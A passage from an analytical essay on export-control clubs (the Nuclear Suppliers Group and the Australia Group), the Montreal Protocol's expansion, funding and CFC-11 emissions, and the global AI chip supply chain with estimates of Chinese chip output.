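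The new list had 67 categories of dual-use items that could help produce nuclear material or build the weapon itself. Members word each entry narrowly to catch only items that are "significant" and "controllable", according to the group's latest account of itself, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The older trigger list is looser because its entries are illustrations, and officials have to judge whether an item was specially designed for nuclear use.

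Members also agreed that a government that refuses to export a dual-use item should notify the others, and that none of them should approve the same transfer without first consulting it. Under such a rule, Britain would not have had to visit foreign capitals to announce that it had refused to export an inverter, provided that inverters were on the list. By 1994 members were complaining that the notices circulated too slowly, and they moved to a computerised system.

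The third change settled the argument that had stopped the group in 1977. Suppliers would make significant new exports of trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it accepted full-scope safeguards. They could still honour contracts signed by 3 April 1992 and make exceptions when an existing plant needed the supply to operate safely. The group approved the change to the guidelines at a meeting in Lucerne in 1993.

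France had blocked this condition while it stayed outside the treaty. In 1991 it decided to join as a nuclear-weapon state, and it acceded on 3 August 1992. All the group's members were then inside the treaty, so the condition would not disrupt trade between them. But accession does not fully explain France's shift, because by March 1991, while still considering the treaty, France had already let others know that it was ready to move on full-scope safeguards. Both decisions probably came from the same change of outlook, as the end of the Cold War made Gaullist independence less attractive and Iraq made it harder to defend.

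The rule was also a smaller change than it would have been in 1975. Most members, including the United States under a 1978 law, already required some form of full-scope safeguards. British officials reported after Warsaw that the terms had varied and implementation had been patchy. The agreement set the same condition for every seller, so a buyer could no longer avoid it by switching suppliers within the group.

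Members protected some of their interests from the rules. They could not agree on anything stronger than the old promise of restraint on enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the subject stayed on their agenda for much of the next two decades. Britain's defence ministry worried that other members might apply the dual-use rules to nuclear-weapon states, which would have made it harder to buy equipment for British warheads.

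Stewart concludes that the group became a "functional regime" only in these years. Its members now had annual meetings, a common safeguards condition, controls on dual-use items and a way to share information, all of which they had discussed but not agreed on in the 1970s. This is convincing as a description of the group's procedures, but it is hard to reconcile with Gheorghe's history, which credits a suppliers' cartel that began in 1975 with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. If the group barely worked before 1992, the earlier slowdown must have had more to do with something else, such as American and Soviet pressure on individual governments. Stewart also studies how the group came to have these procedures without measuring whether later weapons programmes found it harder to buy what they needed, so the account does not show that better procedures led to better results.

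In 1994 the group drew another lesson from Iraq and agreed that a supplier should refuse any transfer it thinks would contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, even if the buyer belongs to the treaty and meets every formal condition. That year there were complaints that Russia was ignoring the new safeguards rule by supplying India with enriched uranium and a power plant.

### Germs, pumps and fermenters

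The Australia Group needed less rebuilding because it had never stopped meeting. It had also begun to widen its controls before the Gulf War. According to NTI, members began to address biological weapons in 1990, after growing evidence that states were diverting dual-use materials to make them. MP-IDSA attributes this step to what United Nations inspectors found in Iraq, but the inspectors started work only in 1991, so their findings could at most have strengthened biological controls that were already under way.

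The war probably sped up work on chemical controls. After years of slow additions to the core list, members agreed in May 1991 to require export licenses for every chemical on the warning list. At the same meeting they drew up a list of dual-use equipment, which they adopted that December.

According to the Arms Control Association, the equipment lists include the reactors, storage tanks, pumps and valves of a chemical plant, and the fermenters and freeze-dryers of a biological laboratory. Other lists cover toxins such as ricin and the organisms that cause diseases such as smallpox and foot-and-mouth. The equipment matters because a state that can build its own plant may be able to make precursors that nobody will sell it. But pumps have even more harmless buyers than textile chemicals do, so officials have to review more innocent export applications.

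In June 2002 the Australia Group adopted formal guidelines with a catch-all control and the "no undercut" rule. It also extended its controls to know-how that a company sends by telephone, fax or e-mail, and to sales that might reach terrorists. By then the nuclear and chemical clubs shared many of the same tools, either because they had borrowed them or because they had found them independently.

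| Rule | Nuclear group | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|
| Members notify one another of refusals | 1992 | 1989 |
| Members license dual-use equipment from a common list | 1992 | 1991 |
| A member consults before approving what another has refused | 1992 | 2002 |
| Catch-all control | 2004 | 2002 |

For thirteen years, an Australia Group member could learn that another member had refused a customer and sell to that customer without telling the member that had refused. The catch-all control dealt with the problem that had delayed Britain in 1978. Officials could now stop a suspicious shipment of inverters without first adding inverters to a control list, though they still had to know or suspect what the inverters were for.

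The Australia Group has continued alongside the Chemical Weapons Convention, which might have made it unnecessary. Governments concluded the convention in 1992, and it took effect in 1997. It forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply. All the group's participants belong to the convention. They describe their export controls as a practical way to carry it out, since a government that has promised not to help anyone make chemical weapons needs some means of checking what its companies sell. The Australian Government (2026), which permanently chairs the group, repeated in March that the group would support the convention.

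Recent evidence from Syria favours keeping both the Chemical Weapons Convention and export controls. The former Syrian government joined the convention in 2013 and declared its weapons. In May 2026 the OPCW's director-general reported a significant find of munitions, chemicals and equipment that the former government had never declared. The Australia Group (2026) welcomed the report at its June meeting. Syria's promise under the convention had not been enough, just as Iraq's promise under the nuclear treaty had not been. However, the find does not show that the group's export controls kept anything out of Syria.

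### How a state gets in

In both clubs, every existing member must agree before a new one can enter. The nuclear group adopted its procedure in 1993, and asks members to consider whether the candidate:

- can supply listed items, or has them pass through its territory;
- follows both sets of guidelines and has export-control law to enforce them;
- belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a regional nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty or an equivalent agreement, and fully complies with it;
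- supports wider efforts against weapons of mass destruction.

The members weigh these factors when deciding whether to admit a state. A state that meets all of them is not entitled to join, and the members could in principle admit one that does not meet them all.

The Australia Group asks applicants for proven compliance with the chemical and biological conventions and effective export controls on everything on the Group's lists. Each member also considers whether it would be willing to share intelligence with the applicant. This question makes sense because members exchange tips about suspicious buyers, but it is awkward for the applicant, which cannot settle it by passing a law.

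The nuclear group had 15 members in 1978 and 29 by June 1993, when Argentina and South Africa were applying, according to NonProArchive's *Page 91 from FCO 177-1350*. Both joined and have since chaired the group. It now has 48 participating governments. The latest arrivals in NTI's chronology, Mexico and Serbia, first attended in 2013. The Australia Group grew from 20 states at the end of 1990 to 40 by 2008, and now has 43 participants (42 states and the European Union).

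The Australia Group is less diverse than its membership of 42 states suggests. Twenty-seven of them belong to the European Union and already share one body of export-control law, and much of the group's growth came as the Union expanded. The chair therefore has fewer separate positions to reconcile than 42 vetoes imply, and the number of members is a poor guide to how much chemical production the group has added.

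A state can also follow either club's rules without joining. To commit to the nuclear group's rules, it writes to the head of the IAEA, and the members may count this in its favour if it later applies to join. It gains no vote and no access to confidential information. Few states have made the equivalent commitment to the Australia Group. Albania and Montenegro did so in 2025, the first since Kazakhstan ten years earlier.

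### China joins and India waits

China joined the nuclear group in 2004. *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the country had issued regulations on nuclear exports and nuclear dual-use items from the 1990s onwards. Its entry brought a major supplier under the common rules, though not completely. NTI notes that China kept supplying Pakistan under older contracts, as Russia did with India. Pakistan has never accepted full-scope safeguards.

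India was a harder case, because the group had been formed in response to India's nuclear test. In July 2005 the United States and India announced plans for civil nuclear cooperation. The group's 1992 rule barred this, because India had never joined the treaty and would not open its weapons facilities to inspection. In September 2008 the members agreed to an exception for India alone. It let them sell India trigger-list and dual-use items for peaceful use in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards, if the sale met the group's other conditions.

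In return, India had offered to separate its civil plants from its military ones, put the civil ones under safeguards and accept additional inspection powers for the IAEA. It would also follow the group's guidelines, help limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, work towards a treaty to end production of material for bombs, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. These commitments stopped well short of full-scope safeguards. India could now import fuel and reactors while running uninspected plants, which the 1992 rule was meant to prevent.

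The exception gave India access to the market but not membership in the group. When India sought membership at the Seoul meeting in June 2016, a bloc of states led by China opposed the bid. China said the group first needed a non-discriminatory way to admit states outside the treaty, and it continued to object through a special meeting that November and the 2017 annual meeting. In January 2019 it said India must sign the treaty. Pakistan had also applied, in May 2016. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says both bids failed because neither country is a party to the treaty.

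That explanation is incomplete, because China was already a member in 2008 and did not block the exception. China may have treated membership differently because any member of a consensus group can veto new applicants, so India could have kept out Pakistan, China's partner, for good. China's stated principle and its interest both gave it reason to keep India out, so it is hard to tell how much each counted.

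In 2026 India still had support for joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group but no seat. Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to the bid in June, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. In July Australia repeated its backing and signed the arrangement needed to begin long-term uranium sales to India under IAEA safeguards. ETV Bharat's *Uranium From Australia Will Boost India's Nuclear Energy Plans* (2026) reports that India wants to raise its nuclear capacity from 8.9 gigawatts to 100 by 2047. India has said it wants membership to get nuclear materials. The Australian deal shows that it can already buy them, but a seat would also give it a say in the group's rules.

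India had an easier path into the Australia Group. The United States backed its entry in November 2010, and it joined in January 2018. The Australia Group (2025) still described India as the newest member at the group's fortieth anniversary. India belonged to both the chemical and biological conventions, so it did not face the obstacle of principle that its weapons raised in the nuclear group. China also could not veto India's entry, because it is not a member. Russia is not a member either, and both countries control some but not all of the group's items under their own laws.

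### Russia after 2022

The invasion of Ukraine affected the two clubs differently because Russia belongs only to the nuclear group. The Soviet Union was a member from the start, and the group can adopt nothing without Russia's agreement. Russia is one of the states that the Australia Group's members discuss.

At their June 2026 meeting, the Australia Group's members named Russia, along with Iran and North Korea, as a concern in the spread of chemical and biological weapons. They were concerned about Russia's alleged part in poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and deplored the battlefield use of riot control agents against Ukraine, which three OPCW reports had confirmed. They also called on all countries to apply strict export controls to chloropicrin, a choking agent allegedly used against Ukraine.

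The nuclear group's public statements are quite different. An Argentine diplomat spoke for the group's chair at the nuclear treaty's review conference in May 2026. His speech, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), reviewed four years of work without mentioning Russia or Ukraine. He reported that members had kept meeting every year and had agreed changes to both control lists in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Some changes were very specific. In 2025, members lowered a temperature range in the entry for turboexpanders and added helium, according to the group's slides for the conference.

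So the war has not stopped the technical work. But these statements cannot show whether members still share what they know about weapons programmes, which is the work most likely to suffer when governments distrust each other. Russia also has its own reason to maintain the lists, since it is a large nuclear exporter and gains when its rivals face the same conditions.

### The charge of discrimination

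Developing countries had called the London group a cartel in the 1970s, and the reforms did not end the complaint. States outside the nuclear group say it imposes conditions they had no part in writing and tries to deprive them of the benefits of nuclear technology.

In their fullest reply, an account that the IAEA circulated in May 2026, the group's members say that few states in the treaty have ever been refused a listed item, and that almost all refusals have concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. Most of the group's members lack a complete nuclear fuel industry, so they import a great deal and have to give the same assurances as everyone else. The group has no mechanism for limiting supply, and each government decides on its own licences. Members defend their closed meetings by saying that confidentiality allows frank discussion, and point out that they publish the resulting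 rules.

Some of this is persuasive. The full-scope safeguards rule has support beyond the group, because the treaty's members, most of them developing countries, endorsed it at their 1995 conference. The claim about refusals is harder to assess, since the group publishes no figures, and a count of refusals would leave out customers who never applied because they expected to fail. The statement also does not answer the complaint about participation, because a state that gets every licence it asks for may still object that others decided the terms.

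The Indian exception weakens the reply further. The group's slides list a "common, non-discriminatory standard" among its goals, but countries that gave up the option of nuclear weapons had to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities, while India kept its weapons and received an exemption. Supporters could argue, perhaps correctly, that the exception brought more Indian plants under inspection than the old rule had, but they would still be defending different treatment for India.

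The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mainly developing states, objects to the Australia Group on the grounds that the movement's members have already renounced chemical and biological weapons in two binding treaties. It also argues that export controls break the biological convention's promise of the fullest possible technical exchange. Outsiders also find the group's entry criteria too strict, and say that rejecting an applicant amounts to accusing it of wanting such weapons.

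The members answer that the controls complement the two conventions and that a government refuses a licence only when it has a particular worry about diversion. Iraq and Syria both broke treaty promises, which supports the case for having controls as well as treaties. It is a weaker justification for requiring licences for exports to the many states that kept their promises. Members are selective about whom they admit because they need to share intelligence, but this also means that friendship with the existing members counts. No African state belongs to the Australia Group, but the nuclear group has had a South African chair, and in 2025 it held a seminar for African governments during its annual meeting in Cape Town.

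The United Nations Security Council, though itself a small body, has since weakened the objection somewhat. Its Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to control exports that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments outside the clubs now need control lists anyway, and many copy the clubs' lists.

### What the extra members changed

Britain's inverter list offers a rough test of whether admitting more members helped. In 1978 Britain did not approach eleven countries and regions that it thought could produce inverters. Seven of them are now in the nuclear group: Spain, Russia, the Eastern European states, China, South Korea, South Africa and Brazil. India, Pakistan, Israel and Iran remain outside. A buyer in Pakistan's position would therefore face common rules in most of the places Britain did not approach. The gain in coverage looks real, although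 the test covers only one item and having rules does not guarantee that members will refuse sales. The Australia Group does less well on the same test because it still lacks China and Russia.

Adding members did not clearly make decisions harder. France alone blocked full-scope safeguards when the nuclear group had seven members and again when it had fifteen. The group adopted them in 1992, when it had nearly twice as many members. In 2013, when it was almost as large as it is now, it finished a three-year review of its lists that produced 54 agreed amendments. Agreement depended more on whether a determined member objected than on how many members a club had.

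New members can bring new objections, though. The nuclear group gained a major supplier when it admitted China, but China has kept India out since 2016. In 2024, members finished a five-year review of the technology and commercial practice around enrichment plants and decided not to change the guidelines. The Australia Group has avoided this kind of deadlock by leaving out the states most likely to object, but it has still moved slowly. It discussed Novichok nerve agents in June 2018, three months after an attack with one in England, and added their precursors to its list in February 2020.

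## How the Montreal Protocol grew from 24 signatories to every state

Unlike the nuclear and chemical clubs, which could choose their new members, the Montreal Protocol was open to every state from the start, and its members had to persuade the states that mattered to join. China and India together had about two billion people in 1990. At the treaty's ceiling for developing members, they would have used about 600,000 tonnes of CFCs a year. World production in 1986 was about 1,030,000 tonnes, so growth in these two countries could have cancelled a 50% cut everywhere else.

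China and India were far below that level. Even in the mid-1990s, China used about 58,000 weighted tonnes a year and India under 7,000, or roughly 50 grams and 7 grams per person. But both expected many more households to buy refrigerators, and India already made its own CFCs. Both governments objected that richer countries had caused nearly all the damage and now wanted poorer ones to buy more expensive substitutes from a few Western firms. The 1987 text had left open who would pay for the switch, and both governments would stay out until someone offered to do so.

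The members also began to want more than a 50% cut, and at Helsinki in May 1989 they called for an end to CFCs by 2000. That made the states outside the treaty even more important, because any plant there would then have the remaining customers to itself.

### The London bargain

In London in June 1990, the members agreed to end CFC production and consumption by 2000, with ten more years for developing countries. They also set up the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay for developing members to switch to substitutes. Its first budget was $160 million for 1991–1993, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. The United States had opposed new money until a few weeks before the meeting, but accepted the fund with a text stating that it set no precedent for other environmental problems.

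Seven industrial and seven developing countries sit on the fund's executive committee. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can impose their terms. The amended treaty also acknowledged that developing countries' ability to keep their promises would depend on receiving the money and technology. A country that thought the help inadequate could notify the other members, who then had to meet to consider the complaint before they could begin non-compliance proceedings against it.

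China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

The fund pays "incremental cost", the extra expense to a firm of giving up a controlled chemical. Suppose a refrigerator factory uses 50 tonnes of CFCs a year and needs $600,000 of new equipment, of which $100,000 is an upgrade it would have bought anyway. Its new refrigerant costs $80,000 more in the first year, and other savings come to $20,000. The incremental cost is then $500,000 plus $60,000, or $560,000. If a company from an industrial country owns a fifth of the factory, the fund deducts a fifth, leaving a grant of $448,000, or about $9 for each kilogram of CFCs eliminated. In 1995 the committee set ceilings on the grant per kilogram, such as $13.76 for household refrigerators, to stop the money going to expensive conversions while cheaper ones waited. It also refused to pay for capacity installed after July 1995, so that firms could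 not build CFC plants in order to be paid for converting them.

The fund also paid producers to close, so the treaty's richer members were in effect paying to end the outside supply they had feared in 1987. In 1999 the fund agreed to give China $150 million and India $82 million to end CFC production in stages by 2010. China stopped general production in 2007 and India in 2008.

According to the Multilateral Fund, the members set its budget every three years, based on an expert panel's report. The new contributions they agreed for 1991 to 2026 total about $5.2 billion, though some governments have not paid in full. Headline budgets are larger because they include unspent money. The 2021–2023 budget was $540 million, $475 million of it new, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks*. The record $965 million budget for 2024–2026 included about $429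 million due or left over from the previous period, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*.

In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $360 million in new contributions, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. New contributions therefore fall by almost a third. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion was needed, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

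### Trade bans or money?

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett credits much of the treaty's growth to the trade bans in its 1987 text. A state outside the treaty lost trade with every member, so staying out meant losing more trade as membership grew.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 100 identical states and that joining costs each one 6 units, net of the gains from its own cuts. An outsider loses 0.1 units of trade for every member. It stays out when there are 30 members, because it loses only 3 units, but joins when there are 80, because it would otherwise lose 8. The tipping point is 60 members. Below that, members leave, and above it, each new member increases the trade losses of the states still outside, until all 100 have joined.

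Getting to 60 is the hard part. The treaty's entry-into-force clause helped, because a state that ratified early was not bound until enough large consumers had ratified too. The threat of trade bans also had to be believable. Sanctions usually hurt the country that imposes them, which gives it a reason to back down. Barrett argues that members had reason to impose these bans, because without them CFC production would have moved to countries outside the treaty.

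China and India are difficult cases for this argument. The bans were in the text from 1987, but neither country joined until the fund existed, with $80 million of its first budget reserved for them. Their size also gave them some protection from the bans, because a country with a billion people can make CFCs and refrigerators for its own market. But the bans had barely begun when they joined, and the one on products such as refrigerators and air conditioners, which China hoped to export, took effect only in 1993. Because the fund and the bans started at nearly the same time, the dates don't show how much each influenced the two countries' decisions to join.

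South Korea is better evidence for Barrett. Its firms exported refrigerators, cars and electronics, and it joined in February 1992 even though it did not at first qualify for the treaty's help to developing countries, because it used too much CFC per person.

The threat of trade bans was somewhat weaker than it looked, because in 1993 the members decided that they could not feasibly ban goods made with CFCs but containing none, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. Customs officers could not have identified them. No large holdout ever tested the remaining bans.

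Another explanation, persuasive for rich countries, is that substitutes made the cuts cheap. In 1988 the EPA estimated that the original treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer. Even if the benefit estimate was a hundred times too high, the cuts would have been worth making, and no trade ban was needed to persuade the US government. Cheaper substitutes would also lower the tipping point in the example above. If joining cost 2 units, 20 members would be enough.

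Low costs are a weaker explanation for why poorer countries joined. They benefited less because many of their people had darker skin and so a lower risk of skin cancer. Using CFCs in existing equipment also remained cheaper than using the new coolants, or there would have been no black market in CFCs in the 1990s.

The payments probably best explain when China and India joined, and the trade bans help explain why no country found it worthwhile to stay out permanently. Barrett also gives the payments a role, arguing that they made it fair to threaten outsiders with a loss of trade, and so made the threat acceptable to poorer countries.

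### From half to nothing

Members of the treaty can tighten the schedule for a chemical already listed through an adjustment, which binds all of them once adopted. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The London Amendment kept the two-thirds vote for adjustments but replaced the requirement for a minimum share of consumption with one for majorities of both developing and industrial members.

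| Decision | Chemicals | Industrial countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal 1987 | CFCs | 50% cut from 1998 | up to ten years later |
| London 1990 | CFCs | end by 2000 | end by 2010 |
| Copenhagen 1992 | CFCs | end by 1996 | end by 2010 |
| Copenhagen 1992 | HCFCs | end by 2030 | no dates yet |
| Montreal 2007 | HCFCs | nearly all by 2020 | nearly all by 2030 |
| Kigali 2016 | HFCs | 85% cut by 2036 | 80% by 2045 or 85% by 2047 |

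Each round of controls covered the substitutes that firms had sold in response to the previous round. HCFCs still did some damage to ozone, and HFCs, which do none, are powerful greenhouse gases. The 2022 ozone assessment estimated that limits on HFCs would avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Developing countries had two schedules for limiting HFCs. China took the earlier one, and India was among the countries that obtained the later one.

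Timor-Leste ratified the Protocol in September 2009, and every state in the United Nations was then a party. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* calls it one of the rare treaties to achieve universal ratification. The Kigali Amendment had 164 parties, according to a release reprinted by Carbon News. Its ban on HFC trade with non-parties doesn't start until 2033, so most governments joined well before they would have lost any trade by staying out. They may have joined in anticipation of the ban, but the Multilateral Fund was already paying for projects. In 2025 it supported 109 projects to reduce HFCs, worth about $53 million.

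### The black market of the 1990s

From January 1996, industrial countries could no longer make new CFCs for most uses, but millions of their cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12. Developing countries could legally produce CFCs until 2010. Russia was supposed to stop in 1996 but did not close its plants until the end of 2000, after donor governments had paid for the closure through the World Bank.

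The American tax on CFCs, $5.35 a pound in 1995, was far more than the chemical cost to make, so importers who evaded it made a large profit. Some smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled, since trade in used CFCs was still legal. Others declared that their cargo was bound for Latin America, then sold it in the United States. Customs officers in Miami reportedly ranked CFCs second only to cocaine by value among the port's contraband. Nobody could measure the traffic directly, but estimates for industrial countries in the mid-1990s ranged from about 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year. The higher figure would have been about 2% of world production in 1986.

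In 1997 the members agreed that every country should license its imports and exports of controlled chemicals, so that officials in the importing and exporting countries could compare records. The smuggling faded as old cars left the road and other countries closed their plants. The members still have not settled how far to go against illegal trade. At their November 2026 meeting they failed to agree even on additional voluntary tools.

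### CFC-11 from eastern China

By 2010 governments were reporting almost no production of CFC-11. Old foam and refrigerators would keep leaking it for decades, but the leaks should have shrunk each year. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American atmospheric agency, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2016 than in 2002–2012, an increase of a quarter.

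The gap in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a new source in the north. A change in winds could also have explained part of the slowdown in CFC-11's decline. The extra CFC-11 measured in Hawaii arrived in air that carried other industrial gases from eastern Asia.

The Environmental Investigation Agency then sent people to ask Chinese foam makers what they used. Its July 2018 report named 18 companies in ten provinces that admitted using CFC-11. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal HCFC, and it had become more attractive because China was limiting HCFC supplies to meet its own treaty schedule.

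In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source of the rise in CFC-11 emissions with measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When concentrations spiked, they used weather models to trace where the air had been. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000, and the increase came mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was at least 40–60% of the global rise. The stations could not detect emissions from much of the world, so the rest could have come from elsewhere in China or from other countries.

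China's government said its inspections had found only small amounts of illegal production and use, too little to account for the measurements. But it closed illegal sites, increased inspections and promised new monitoring stations. Global emissions fell back to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, 18,000 below the 2014–2018 average, according to a second paper by Montzka's group in 2021. A companion paper by Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes. This quick fall suggests the source was mostly new production, because a government cannot stop leaks from old foam.

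The extra 13,000 tonnes equalled a little over 1% of the CFCs the world made in 1986. Production restraint could survive a leak of that size with a modest delay to the ozone layer's recovery. But under export denial, 1% of world output could be all a small weapons programme needed.

The discovery also depended on where the stations happened to be. In November 2026 the members discussed adding stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on terms for the host countries.

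### What still escapes

By the usual count, the treaty has ended 99.5% of the production and use of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. That count leaves out feedstocks, the chemicals that factories turn into other products. Governments exempted feedstocks and their emissions from the treaty's controls on the assumption that only 0.5% would escape, according to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. They project that 3.6% will escape over 2024–2100, which could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

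Emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that is mostly a by-product of making an HCFC, also exceed what governments report. The members responded in November 2026 by encouraging one another to share measurements voluntarily and asking their scientific panel for more analysis.

The 2022 assessment projected that, under existing policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Only the executive summary of the next assessment has been released, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The 2026 Antarctic hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds. Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, estimated that the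 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been the same as in 2000, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

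## Who makes AI chips

A chemical company could make CFCs in a single plant, so a country's share of world output was a fair guide to its power over supply. But the work of making an AI chip is divided among companies in several countries. The chip contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and usually stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which store data and feed it to the logic dies very quickly.

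### From design to finished chip

A design company draws the circuits and usually pays others to manufacture them. The four leading designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, are all American. Broadcom, another American firm, handles the physical design of Google's chips and orders them from the factory, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates chip output. Huawei is the leading designer in China.

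New chips are much faster than old ones, so simply counting chips can mislead. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, measures them in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A million chips half as fast as an H100 count as 500,000. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* uses this unit to compare five large designers in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia shipped 65.5% of their combined computing power, Google about 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and Huawei 3%. The four American firms together shipped 97%, though the comparison leaves out smaller designers, some of them Chinese.

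The factory that makes the logic die needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on a silicon wafer. The densest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines.

Other machines etch, coat, polish, cut and inspect the wafers. The main suppliers of tools for stacking dies, as listed by Epoch AI, are spread across several countries. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, Tokyo Electron and DISCO are Japanese, Besi is Dutch and EV Group is Austrian. The materials are just as specialised. 3M, for example, is listed for the step of gluing a wafer to a carrier so that the wafer survives thinning. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 times or more before the chip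 reaches its buyer.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing heavily in Arizona and also in Japan and Germany, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that AI chips from the four American designers used only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025. Phones, PCs and other products took the rest, so AI chip designers can get more wafers by outbidding phone makers.

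The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much tighter. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it, and the four designers bought over 90% of it by value in 2025. By the end of that year, HBM made up about two-thirds of the cost of a chip's components. All three makers had in effect sold out by May 2026, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

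Epoch AI's model for 2026 implies that the three companies make about 99% of the world's HBM. In the model, Nvidia gets 52% of the world's supply, 73 times as much as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, so Huawei's Chinese supply is about 0.7% of the world total. Huawei takes roughly three-quarters of Chinese output, which means Chinese firms make about 1% of the world's HBM.

TSMC then packages the logic and memory together using a method called CoWoS, which puts them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. A shortage of CoWoS capacity held back chip production until early 2025. TSMC has expanded this capacity from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later.

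| Step | Leading firms | Where they are based | Their combined share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | United States | 97% of computing power from five large designers, late 2025 |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | 100% |
| Other tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron, DISCO | United States, Japan | varies by tool |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | about 90%, 2025 |
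| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | about 99%, 2026 |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | nearly all leading AI chips |

### Firms, states and legal control

The number of firms at a step is a poor guide to how many governments have power over it. Several companies compete in chip design, but the American government has authority over all the leading ones. Three companies in South Korea and the United States make HBM, so neither government could cut off the whole supply alone. TSMC dominates fabrication, but it depends on machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and any of those governments could stop it from expanding by withholding them.

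Legal control can also extend beyond a country's own factories. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The December 2024 version covers foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American chip, and a chip counts as American if an American machine was used to make it. Allen and Goldston conclude that this definition includes effectively every chip on earth. On paper, a machine built abroad could therefore fall under American law because of an ordinary chip in its electronics.

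A legal claim over a foreign factory gives a government less control than having the factory at home, because enforcing the claim usually takes some help from the other government. Allen and Goldston find that American allies often have no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, but can generally restrict advanced chips and tools if they choose to. The allies' willingness and capacity to enforce the rules therefore matter as well as their laws. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States cannot slow China much without help from the countries that make memory chips and chipmaking machines.

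### How many chips China makes

Estimates of Chinese output in 2025 range from 200,000 to 800,000 chips. The first three rows below are second-hand, taken from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute. All the figures are for Huawei except the Commerce Department's, which is for China as a whole, although McGuire sometimes treats Huawei's output and China's as the same.

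| Source of the estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Commerce | 200,000 | none |
| SemiAnalysis, a research firm | 200,000–300,000 | none |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | none |
| McGuire, main scenario | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, deliberately high scenario | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

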